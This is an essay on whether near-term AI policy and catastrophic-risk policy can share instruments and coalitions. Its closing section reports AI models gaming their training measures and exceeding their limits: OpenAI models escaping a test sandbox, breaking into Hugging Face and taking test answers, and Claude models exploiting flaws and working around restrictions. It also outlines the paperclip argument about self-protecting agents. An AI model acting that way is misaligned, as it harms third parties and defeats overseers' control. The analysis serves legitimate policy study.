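# Near-term AI policy and catastrophic-risk policy: whether they can share instruments and work together

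## The two agendas before 2017

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the set of laws, agencies, standards and public spending that governments use to try to steer AI. Two groups have shaped much of the debate about it. One group pursues the near-term agenda, which covers harms from AI now in use, such as bias, fraud, loss of privacy and danger to children. The other pursues the catastrophic-risk agenda, called "long-term" in older texts, which covers the chance that far more capable AI will help someone kill people on a mass scale, or will act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct (loss of control). Both groups have to use the same policy instruments, the tools through which a government acts. Lawmakers created most of these instruments to address present harms, or without considering AI.

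### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

The AI that companies sold and governments bought before 2017 was narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small range of tasks, such as face recognition or credit scoring. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, lists game playing, translation, image recognition and ad targeting among the uses of narrow AI. Each use needed its own methods, and nobody had managed to extend a narrow solution into general ability.

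Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines it as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence "in a wide variety of cognitive tasks". The definition in the White House report requires the full range of cognitive tasks, so it would exclude a machine that could do most office work but not all of it, while the first definition might include it.

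Superintelligence, a more distant prospect, is AI far more capable than people in nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

One example of what people on the near-term side worry about is the commercial software that American judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that the algorithms wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as they did white defendants. Crawford and Calo (2016) cite this finding in the journal *Nature*, alongside a hospital case in which the cause of the error is easier to see. A program learned from patient records to predict which people with pneumonia would develop complications. It mostly worked, but it recommended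 sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the records rarely listed them as having needed further care, and the program classified them as low-risk.

The best-known example on the catastrophic-risk side is a hypothetical machine much more intelligent than people, with the goal of making paperclips. Everitt and colleagues set out the reasoning behind it, which comes largely from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so the machine's intelligence will not lead it to pursue human happiness instead of paperclips. Some intermediate goals are useful whatever the final goal is. The machine will make more paperclips if it improves itself, gathers resources, and protects itself and its goal from interference. Eventually its plans will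 conflict with people's, even if nobody designed it to be malicious, and the more intelligent party usually wins such a conflict.

The argument depends on the machine being an agent that makes plans in pursuit of a goal. Eric Drexler, quoted in the same survey, denies that AGI has to be an agent. He argues that research and development could become superhuman through many specialised tools, none of which makes plans. Bostrom replies that a tool becomes more useful as its owners delegate more to it, and that competing organisations may be unable to resist building an agent.

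### How the split arose

The worry about superintelligence has a long history in print. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good was hopeful as well as worried, and the paper's abstract begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

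Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 2010 Chalmers reconstructed the argument, with more caution about dates, from three premises: there will be human-level AI; soon afterwards, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that, superintelligence. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will to continue, or active prevention. Policy could be a form of active prevention, though Chalmers was not writing about policy. The weak point in the argument is the step from somewhat better machines to vastly better ones. Toby Walsh, one of the critics whom Everitt and colleagues discuss, points out that a dog that thinks faster will still not beat a decent human at chess, and that each further improvement may be harder to find than the last.

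Few academics took up the idea. Chalmers reports that the discussion moved to internet forums, popular books and workshops outside the universities. AI's record also discouraged interest. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Failures like this were followed by a lean period known as the AI winter, and most researchers turned from general intelligence to systems for particular jobs. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces the split to this period. Mainstream researchers came to define their field partly by the topics they refused to speculate about, and some feared they would lose respectability if they talked about human-level machines.

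From about 2010, large datasets and faster computers made deep learning practical, and narrow AI systems began to work very well. In deep learning, many layers of simple units learn to pick out patterns, and then patterns among those patterns. On one widely used image-recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. Baum observes that this progress gave both agendas more cause for concern. Hospitals, carmakers and courts now had AI that could do immediate harm, and forecasts of much more powerful machines seemed less absurd.

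Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* appeared in 2014. Brundage (2015) notes in a review that the book roughly follows its subtitle, beginning with the ways people might reach a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Its tone was sober and philosophical, celebrities repeated its warning, and people began to take a formerly fringe idea seriously.

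Critics soon pushed back. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about future AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, made a more political argument in the June 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Crawford wrote that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences, and that this "hand-wringing" was a distraction from the discrimination engineers were building into working systems. For people who already faced bias, Crawford wrote, "the threats are here", but the loudest voices in the debate were "affluent white men", for whom a machine predator was perhaps the biggest threat left.

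The distraction argument holds that attention to future catastrophe takes attention and resources from present harms. It returned in 2023 as part of a much larger dispute. The early version combined this claim about resources with one about who sets the agenda, and the evidence for the resource claim was thin. Donors paid for conferences on superintelligence, but that doesn't show they would otherwise have paid for audits of sentencing software. In government, present concerns got more attention, if anything. The White House held public workshops on AI in 2016, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, reported that many speakers put short-term concerns ahead of AGI, though some of the issues they discussed would matter for AGI too.

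Crawford and Calo, who had helped to organise the workshops, put the case more constructively that October. They counted thought experiments about powerful machines among three common responses to the social effects of AI, along with complying with rules after release and designing with users' values in mind. They called all three valuable but insufficient, and argued for studying whole social settings. One of their examples is the Chicago police's use of an algorithm to list people likely to be involved in a shooting. According to research they cite, the lists made the police more likely to target some people and did not reduce crime.

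Baum calls the two camps "presentist" and "futurist." Some futurists want to build a machine with general intelligence. Others start from the principle that all lives count equally, including future ones. Because there may be a great many future lives, they conclude that even a small chance of ruining the whole future matters more than most present problems. Presentists prefer real systems to speculation, and they remember how earlier hype hurt their field. Baum, who goes on to propose that the camps work together, finds it ironic that the principle of equality that makes racial bias wrong also leads some futurists to give that bias little attention.

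Baum's labels classify AI experts and fit policy work badly. Many of the presentists were engineers who took no interest in the social effects of AI, present or future. The near-term and catastrophic-risk agendas are narrower, since people in both want governments to act.

### Policy as it stood

AI policy has few instruments. A statute is a law that a legislature passes; it can forbid something, impose duties or set up an agency. Agency power is what a statute allows a regulator to do without going back to the legislature. For example, the US road-safety regulator can recall vehicles that pose an unreasonable risk. A standard is a shared specification for building, testing or documenting a product. It is voluntary unless a law makes it binding, as US law does for car safety standards. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one causes. Courts usually apply it after the harm occurs, but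 the prospect of paying can make a company more careful beforehand. A caucus is a voluntary group of members of Congress who share an interest in a subject. It has no power to pass or block bills, but it is useful for teaching members about the subject and gathering votes.

In 2016 some prominent people, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought it too soon to use any of these on AI. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, replied that governments were already doing so. Rules for driverless cars and drones governed AI directly, patent and liability law governed it indirectly, and schools and city planners were making decisions that AI would upset. But few officials understood the technology. When Toyota cars accelerated without warning, the Department of Transportation had to call in NASA to help examine the control systems. Brundage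 and Bryson wanted a federal commission on AI and robotics, adapting the idea from Ryan Calo, who co-wrote the *Nature* article. It would gather expertise for present uses and lead planning for a future in which machines might compete with human intelligence in every area.

The White House report of October 2016 was more cautious. Most commenters had advised against broad regulation of AI, and the National Science and Technology Council told agencies to start by checking whether existing rules already dealt adequately with the risks they covered or needed adapting. The council said that fears of superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near-to-medium term were almost the same whether or not those fears were justified. It held that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle present problems of security, privacy and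 safety, and to fund research on the rest.

The claim that the same policies serve both agendas would settle the dispute if it were true, since nobody would have to choose between them. But it depends on a forecast. The Council thought it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within twenty years, and it saw "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. If general AI is decades away, a government has time to learn from easy cases. If it arrived sooner, the two agendas might require different policies while the agencies were still learning.

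The catastrophic-risk side was still pleased. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AGI safety non-profit, called the result "very promising". The public comments extracted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) help explain why. Bostrom's institute had asked for research on four technical problems, including how to stop an algorithm from resisting interruption and how to oversee one that gets little feedback. OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, suggested public funding for work on systems that follow their users' values. None of these extracts contains a request for a statute or a regulator. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which reported that most researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, came closer to asking for a rule when it urged the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated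 decisions in some settings so that people could keep control of them.

The two agendas still had little policy to fight over or share. Everitt and colleagues, surveying the field in 2018, wrote that public policy on AGI arguably did not exist. Governments had policies on AI as a whole, and AGI could seldom be separated from them. These policies mostly funded research and industry, with some preliminary work on ethical, legal and social questions. The European Union had gone a little further, with transparency requirements for algorithmic decisions in its data protection law and a consultation on liability for AI and robots. They also reported that in the United States, the Trump administration had dropped the policy effort begun under Obama and was concentrating on military AI and cybersecurity.

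Any later rule for more capable systems would therefore start from instruments made for something else, and it was unclear how much of them would carry over. The power to recall a car, for example, works because somebody notices the fault while the cars are still within reach. In a loss of control, people can by definition no longer correct the system, so a recall would come too late, though the engineers whom the agency had hired to judge such faults might still be useful. Similarly, a rule on credit scoring applies to a particular purpose, and a system that can do nearly anything has no single purpose for the rule to apply to. The survey did not settle whether governments would have to rebuild the rules for narrow AI once systems became general or could extend the ones they had.

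## The first arguments for joint policy work, 2016 to 2021

In October 2016, while the White House was telling agencies that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, a column by Baum (2016) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* addressed the dispute over whether near-term or long-term AI deserves more attention. Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, but he did not ask anyone to put catastrophe first. He wrote that the two subjects overlap, and that the debate might be worthwhile if they were unrelated. He argued that some actions help with both: AI researchers could come to value benefit to society above technology for its own sake, they could work on technical problems that present and future systems share, and governments could make better AI policy.

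Baum argues more directly in his 2018 paper that the two camps don't need to settle their argument where an activity serves both, "because either position yields the same prescriptions." But a policy can do some good on both views without being what either view recommends most, and people with limited money and staff have to choose. Most of the writing on joint work between 2016 and 2021 tried to show that shared policies would do both sides some good. It gave much less attention to whether they would do more good than each side could achieve alone.

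### Expertise, wording and institutions

Baum thought governments in 2016 were badly equipped to make AI policy of any kind. Computer scientists had less of a tradition of working with government than biotechnologists or nuclear engineers did. Many people in the technology industry assumed that less regulation was always better, and companies paid AI experts so well that few wanted a government job. As a result, society lacked useful laws and the industry risked getting onerous, unnecessary ones.

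Near-term policy could help to fix this. When a present problem such as driverless cars forces a government to make policy, the government has to hire or train people who understand AI. Those people and the procedures they set up are still there when more capable AI arrives, and what they have learned applies to the new systems too. Baum showed that this process had begun. Legal scholars had learned some of the technical detail while writing about robots, driverless cars and autonomous weapons. Two American scientific societies ran fellowships that temporarily placed scientists and engineers in government, and Baum wanted permanent posts as well.

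The later steps are less certain. Fellowships end, and an official who has become good at AI can earn far more at an AI company. Baum answered that some experts would accept the lower salary if their profession came to value public service highly, so his policy argument depends partly on a change in professional norms that had not yet happened. Some skills also carry over better than others. Knowing how to get test results out of a reluctant company is useful for any kind of AI, but knowing how to compare a credit-scoring program's error rates across racial groups is less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

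Expertise also favours neither agenda. Baum expected it to prevent needless restrictions as well as produce needed ones, and a well-informed agency might reject a rule that both camps want. People have kept making the argument, though, perhaps because it doesn't depend on predicting what later AI will be like. Kubzansky, who heads the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, holds that building laws and guardrails today will reduce present harms and prepare society for the longer-term uncertainties of generative AI.

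Baum also claimed that some policy measures can outlive the technology they were written for. People often complain that law cannot keep up with technical change, and the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses had proposed writing rules in more general terms. Baum's example of such a rule is "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", which new techniques cannot make obsolete because it doesn't mention any particular technique.

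Unfortunately, Baum's wording does not tell a company what to do either. The American road-safety regulator's recall power rests on a test, "unreasonable risk", that is about as general and fits a car of any design. But the regulator has its own engineers, decides what the phrase covers in a given case, and can order a recall. Without someone to interpret and enforce it, a general rule only postpones the disagreement. People in the two camps could both accept a duty to choose the more beneficial design and still disagree about whether a company should let anyone download its model.

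That leaves much of the work to institutions, which Baum also expected to last. His later paper, *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum 2020), uses the United Nations as an example. The Security Council has had the same five permanent members since just after the Second World War, although they arguably no longer reflect current geopolitics, because changing them would require a consensus that countries cannot reach. Baum hoped the Global Partnership on AI would be similarly durable. Canada and France had recently proposed it on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which dates from 1988. The Partnership's founding documents listed present concerns such as privacy, the future of work and human rights, and gave no indication that it would address AGI. Baum thought it might still take up AGI once it was running, if people who cared about the subject took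 part.

The Security Council example also supports a gloomier reading, that lasting institutions may keep their original shape. An AI body that governments create to deal with privacy and jobs could survive for decades without getting authority over anything else. A lasting institution therefore helps the catastrophic-risk agenda if its mandate is broad at the start or easy to widen later, but hinders it if politicians point to the institution as proof that somebody is already handling AI.

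### Leading with near-term issues

Politicians, officials and most AI researchers attend mainly to problems they can already see. Baum therefore advised that it would often be useful to emphasise near-term AI, even for people who were more worried about something else. It is relatively easy to interest people in discrimination, military robots and the safety of medical AI, because these issues matter already or soon will, and because people can care about them without believing in speculative forms of AI.

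Baum saw two ways in which people worried about superintelligence would benefit if AI researchers got used to caring about the consequences of their work. First, professional norms tend to last, and what is now long-term AI may one day be near-term AI. Researchers would then bring the same concern to the new systems. Second, some researchers who had begun to think about ethics would go on to think about future generations, which is how many futurists had become futurists. He wanted the old camps to give way to "societalists", who would develop AI for the good of society, and "intellectualists", who would develop it for its own sake. He rewrote a passage of Kate Crawford's New York Times article to show the change. In his version, "intellectual triumphalism" about AI research replaces worry about superintelligence as the distraction from AI's real problems.

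The evidence for all this is thin. The claim that norms last rests on analogies with norms against slavery, racism and sexism, which took mass movements and legislation to establish. Baum does not estimate how many researchers who take up fairness or car safety will move on to catastrophic risk. The strategy also takes time, since interest has to spread from one subject to the other before the dangerous systems arrive. The near-term side gets help with what it already wanted, while the catastrophic-risk side works now for a benefit that may come later or not at all. If near-term campaigners suspect that their new allies are mainly recruiting, they have reason to wonder how long the help will continue.

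In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described the exchange as more even. They called the divide a mistake and said that the connections deserved more attention. They argued that people concerned with the long term should look at the short term, because research directions, policies and collaborations starting at the time could greatly affect later outcomes. People concerned with the short term could in turn use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

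These are good reasons to read each other's work, but weaker reasons to campaign together. If an early policy can shape later outcomes, it can also make them worse, and anyone who expects a particular bill to do so should oppose it. Forecasts are useful to a privacy campaigner only if they cover the next few years, but in 2019 much of the long-term literature was about machines that most people expected to be decades away.

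### The medium term

Baum's 2020 paper suggests that the camps might share an interest in medium-term AI. His medium-term hypothesis is that there is a period between the near and long term when AI, and the social issues around it, are important from both points of view. The period would come soon enough to interest presentists and be significant enough to interest futurists. He also notes that the medium term might instead be a "dead zone", too opaque to interest presentists and too insignificant to interest futurists.

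Much depends on how the medium term is defined. Baum lists six ways to distinguish near-term from long-term AI: when it arrives, how feasible it is, how certain people are about it, how capable it is, how large its effects are, and how urgent the problem is. He defines near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that already exists or that developers are building with a clear path to release and without needing a major breakthrough. He defines long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is everything between the two, as judged from 2019 or 2020.

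"Near-term" and "long-term" are defined on different scales, so long-term AI could arrive while near-term AI is still in use. The US Air Force plans to fly its B-52H bombers, which date from the 1960s, through the 2050s. If it fits them with targeting software from 2020 and never replaces it, that software will still count as near-term AI thirty years later. Long-term AI could arrive within 25 years, if the earliest estimates in surveys of AI researchers were right.

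The more the techniques and disputes of the near term persist until human-level AI appears, the more likely the hypothesis is to hold. A short medium term makes this more likely. Baum remarks that presentists would be unlikely to take an interest if AGI were 500 years away.

He tried the idea on four areas and got mixed results. The evidence on institutions supported it well, because institutions last. The evidence on the armed forces gave it some support, since they already used AI and the US Department of Defense had asked its advisers about AGI. Military planners also care a great deal about reliability, but their caution depends on peace. Asked whether the United States would remain opposed to autonomous weapons, an official at the Office of Naval Research replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" The United States had opposed unrestricted submarine warfare until the Japanese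 attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and then immediately reversed its position.

Cooperation between developers was harder to judge. Every developer may be better off if all of them take care, but each one gains by being less careful in order to finish first. Governments could regulate, but Baum expected them to guard their sovereignty and agree on little. Private owners can protect a fishery by charging for access, but access to software is hard to restrict. The few makers of advanced chips are better placed to control access, though they would bear the burden while other people got most of the benefit. Developers had begun to organise themselves through groups such as the Partnership on AI, but it was too early to know whether this would work.

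Baum left open whether research towards AGI would earn companies money along the way. If it did, they would have a financial reason to continue and to resist rules, perhaps by paying think tanks to cast doubt on the risks, as tobacco and oil companies had done. Events have largely settled the question. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model as the beginning of "the AGI era", according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The same commercial systems now concern both camps, so the continuity that the hypothesis needs exists. But Baum pictured institutions taking shape over an interval that might last decades, and there is now less time to use that continuity.

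The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an essay on the same theme, has a similar difficulty. It starts from the Collingridge dilemma, which is that nobody can predict a young technology's effects well, but by the time they are clear it is often too late to change them. It recommends looking five to fifteen years ahead, where present trends are still some guide and practices are not yet fixed. That was sensible if AI developed gradually, but if AGI arrives in the first few years of that window, present trends will be a poor guide to the rest of it.

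### Four dimensions in place of one

The philosopher Carina Prunkl and the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone thought that "near" and "long" were poor categories. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they found that people used the words for several things at once: when a problem arises, how advanced the AI is, how well anyone understands the problem, and how many people it affects. One guide to AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by when they occur and long-term issues by how advanced the technology is.

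The confusion had misdirected at least one public argument. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warning of an existential threat by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom had never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

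They proposed four dimensions, each of them a spectrum:

- Capabilities: whether to look at the AI systems of today or at much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether to look at problems that people understand fairly well or at more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to look at effects of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

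Capabilities and impacts are both about time, but separating them reveals a kind of problem that the old labels hid. A simple system in use today can have effects that last for generations, for example by entrenching an inequality or eroding people's expectation of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected this area and placed most of their own work there. Certainty and extremity have more to do with why people choose a subject. People drawn to the largest possible harms have to accept speculation, so those who want solid evidence usually end up studying smaller or more familiar harms.

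Prunkl and Whittlestone used the scheme to sort research, but it works for policies too. For example, it could classify a law that requires bias audits of the software that judges use to predict reoffending, and another that requires companies to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

| Dimension | Bias audits of reoffending software | Biological-weapon tests of frontier models |
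|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Narrow systems in use since before 2016 | The most capable general models, now and in future |
| Impacts | Immediate, though a longer sentence can affect a whole life | Could begin with any new model, and could last for generations |
| Certainty | High that errors occur, lower that audits correct them | Low, because testers must infer from experiments what an attacker could do |
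| Extremity | Grave for each defendant, limited in total scale | Possibly mass casualties |

In 2016 the weapon tests would have been far along the capabilities scale, because no general-purpose model could have given such help. Today both laws would apply to products that companies already sell. The laws still differ widely in certainty and extremity, and these differences explain more of the present disagreement than time does.

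### What remains of the time dimension

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, expect AGI soon. In October 2026 Hassabis said it would come within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI", a lower standard, by 2028 at 50 percent. According to The Decoder, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, and "full AGI", which includes feats such as devising new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Brockman thinks AGI may be here already, though the AGI Society notes that he gave no definition or test.

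Recent experience does not justify dismissing these people, even though they run or helped to found companies that profit from excitement about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public, AI researchers and professional forecasters had all expected less progress than occurred. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen would have been fairly accurate. If Hassabis's forecast could likewise take up to three times as long, AGI would be two to nine years away, though Todd tested the rule only over a much shorter period.

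So it no longer makes sense to set the catastrophic-risk agenda aside simply because its subject is far off. Someone who doubts the forecasts can still object that they are uncertain. An instrument may also take longer to work than the forecasts allow. If a government starts training officials on driverless cars in the hope that they will be ready for AGI in ten years, AGI may arrive before they are ready. This weakens Baum's argument from expertise more than it weakens the case for using agencies that already have expertise. The effects of AI can still last for very different lengths of time, whenever the AI that causes them appears.

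A shorter AGI forecast does not settle what to do, either. Hassabis seems to have changed his forecast but kept his view of regulation. In 2016 he was among those who thought it too early to regulate AI. In October 2026, when he estimated that AGI was two or three years away, he still argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better, and said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Kanchwala points out that this fits awkwardly with what Hassabis had reportedly warned a week earlier, that a serious security incident was likely within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards.

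### Agreement without shared reasons

People who disagree about certainty and extremity might still agree on a law, even if no experiment is likely to settle their disagreement soon. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas call this an incompletely theorized agreement, a term from constitutional law for agreement on a concrete policy among people who disagree about the reasons for it. They credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. Stix was then also coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, so the question was a practical one.

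They give two conditions for using one. The underlying disagreement must look intractable, either because nobody expects an answer soon or because there is too little time to argue it through. The two sides must also share a practical problem that needs urgent attention. The parties should keep talking if another month could settle their differences, and they have time to do so if nothing is urgent.

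Stix and Maas believed that a united community has far more influence on policy than scattered groups have. Officials who see experts quarrelling may start to treat them as lobbies competing for attention. For evidence they turned to three earlier technologies:

- In nanotechnology, the public debate of 2003 between Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of a field split into irreconcilable sides. Stix and Maas call this a missed opportunity to get politicians engaged with responsible development.
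- When biologists learned to recombine DNA in the 1970s, some feared that they would create new infectious diseases. Scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set shared standards. Paul Berg and Maxine Singer, two of the biologists who signed the meeting's summary statement, later argued that its openness had stimulated public interest and informed policy discussion.
- In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists joined in opposing systems for shooting down nuclear missiles. They agreed closely on concrete goals and kept up links with American officials and Soviet scientists. They won over key members of the US administration and prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

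Cooperation preceded success in some of these cases, but they are a poor match for the proposal. The missile-defence scientists agreed on reasons as well as policy, because they had worked out a shared theory of nuclear deterrence, which they also taught to officials. The participants at Asilomar were worried about the same laboratory hazards, whereas the two AI camps worry about different harms. Nobody knows what a united nanotechnology community would have won, and Stix and Maas say only that division may have contributed to the community's weakness. Three cases chosen in hindsight are also not enough to separate the effect of unity from other influences, such as the superpowers' own interest in limiting an expensive weapon.

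Stix and Maas suggested four areas in which the camps might agree. Both might want researchers to take more care over publishing work that others could misuse. Some worry that criminals could exploit such work or use it against vulnerable people, while others fear the open development of very advanced systems. Both camps might also want international rules on military AI, and both might support measures against AI-made disinformation, since a society that cannot tell what is true handles every problem worse. Finally, both might want limits on the use of AI to steer what people see and think. The near-term side worries about surveillance and manipulation, and the other side fears "value lock-in", in which one generation or party uses technology to impose its values on everyone who comes after.

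Only the military example had much history of cooperation. Activists, lawyers and organisations from both sides, including the Future of Life Institute, had worked on it together for years. In the other areas, agreement was a prediction, and several of those areas are policy topics rather than specific policies. Almost everyone opposes disinformation, for example, but a bill has to specify whether a platform must label AI-made video, who checks, and what happens if the label is missing. People who agree on the aim may disagree on each of those points.

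Stix and Maas discuss three weaknesses of their own proposal. One is that an agreement of this kind can be brittle. Because the parties have not examined their reasons for agreeing, they do not know what would make them disagree, and a change in AI may reveal this at a bad moment. Suppose both camps back a norm against publishing the full details of a language model that can write propaganda. Once companies adopt the norm, one side may want the details kept secret for good, while the other wants outside auditors to have them.

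Two groups that quickly agree on one policy may also never have the discussion that would have led both to prefer another. Stix and Maas call such agreements a stopgap for this reason, and they admit that recommending them assumes that AI is urgent and the argument between the groups is intractable. Part of that argument has since proved tractable, because people who disagreed in 2021 about how fast AI would improve have had five years of evidence and could learn from it without agreeing on ethics.

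The remaining danger is that the parties may think they have agreed on a policy when they have agreed only on a vague phrase, such as that developers should ensure responsible AI. Stix and Maas object that such a phrase hides the disagreement without producing any action. They recommend staying close to something specific, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Their advice conflicts with that of Baum, who recommended general wording because it lasts longer. A new kind of AI may fall outside a precise rule sooner than a general one.

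### Shared benefit and the best alternative

None of these papers discusses what each side would give up by working together. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters.

Suppose a near-term group and a catastrophic-risk group each have only enough staff to campaign for one bill this year. The near-term group most wants bias audits of software that predicts reoffending, and the catastrophic-risk group most wants tests of whether frontier models can help people make biological weapons. Each values its favourite bill at 10 and, to keep things simple, the other's at 0. A third bill would make companies report serious AI incidents to a government agency. The near-term group values it at 6, because the reports would expose discrimination and fraud, and the catastrophic-risk group values it at 4, because the reports might give early warning of worse harms.

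The reporting bill benefits both sides, so it passes the test that Baum and the others set. But if all three bills had the same chance of becoming law, each group would do better to ignore it and work on its favourite. The case for joining forces has to be that a joint campaign is more likely to succeed. Say that each group has a 30 percent chance of getting its own bill through alone. Its expected value is then 0.3 × 10, or 3. The result of joining depends on how much unity helps:

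| Campaign | Chance of success | Expected value, near-term group | Expected value, catastrophic-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone, own bill | 30% each | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Together, reporting bill | 40% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Together, reporting bill | 60% | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Together, reporting bill | 80% | 4.8 | 3.2 |

The near-term group gains from the joint campaign only if the campaign has more than a 50 percent chance of success, and the catastrophic-risk group only if the chance is above 75 percent. Between those figures, the near-term group should join and the catastrophic-risk group should decline, even though both want the bill to become law. At 40 percent, both groups do better working separately.

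Joint work therefore requires more than shared benefit. For each group, the joint policy's chance of success multiplied by its value to that group has to exceed the same product for the best thing the group could do alone. Whether it does depends largely on how much a united front improves the odds. Stix and Maas assumed an improvement, but it can't be measured from their three cases. Better evidence required real coalitions, such as those that later formed around state AI laws.

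The condition is easier to meet when cooperation takes little effort. Signing a letter takes a day, so a group need only consider what else it would have done with that day. The groups could also trade support instead of sharing a policy, with each endorsing the other's favourite bill. If that raised each bill's chance of passing from 30 to 45 percent with little effort, each group's expected value would rise from 3 to 4.5, even though neither cares about the other's bill. Baum mentions such trades as a normal part of politics, but he preferred opportunities that "require no compromise or other sacrifice." A trade does require each group to believe that the other will still be there when its own bill comes to a vote, and the two bills must not conflict.

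## Whether present harms and catastrophic risks share causes, 2016 to 2026

Joint campaigns are easier to justify if the harms that worry the two camps have the same causes. A city that cleans its water supply prevents both cholera and typhoid, and nobody has to decide which disease matters more. Between 2016 and 2026, people proposed four links between the present harms of AI and a catastrophe. Both might come from the same technical fault, or from the same bad habits inside AI companies. Present harms might weaken societies until a shock becomes catastrophic, or catastrophic misuse might be ordinary misuse on a larger scale.

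A shared cause is not enough to justify a shared policy, because a government can often remove a harm without changing its cause. Boiling water, for example, protects a household from cholera but leaves the river dirty. The transfer test for each link is whether a policy that succeeds against the present harm would also lower the catastrophic risk.

### Training on an imperfect measure

Engineers can seldom write down exactly what they want an AI system to do, so they pick something measurable that usually goes with it. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train models, a system makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If some behaviour scores well without achieving the engineers' aim, training strengthens it too, because the procedure uses only the score. Researchers call this reward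 hacking.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, used an imaginary cleaning robot to show how a poorly chosen reward can lead to accidents. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make new ones. The paper treated such accidents as an engineering problem in ordinary machine learning that could be studied without assuming superintelligence, so researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with catastrophic risks could both work on it.

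Real examples later appeared in commercial products. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days, because the chatbot had begun to flatter people and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened another reward that kept flattery in check. Such ratings can reward flattery as well as help, because people usually approve of being told they are right.

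In the best-known case of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), it was testing how well the models could attack computer systems, and had turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a network where they could do little except install software. The models found an unknown flaw in that setup and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in and took the answers from its database. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

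Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, though Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributed most of this behavior to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

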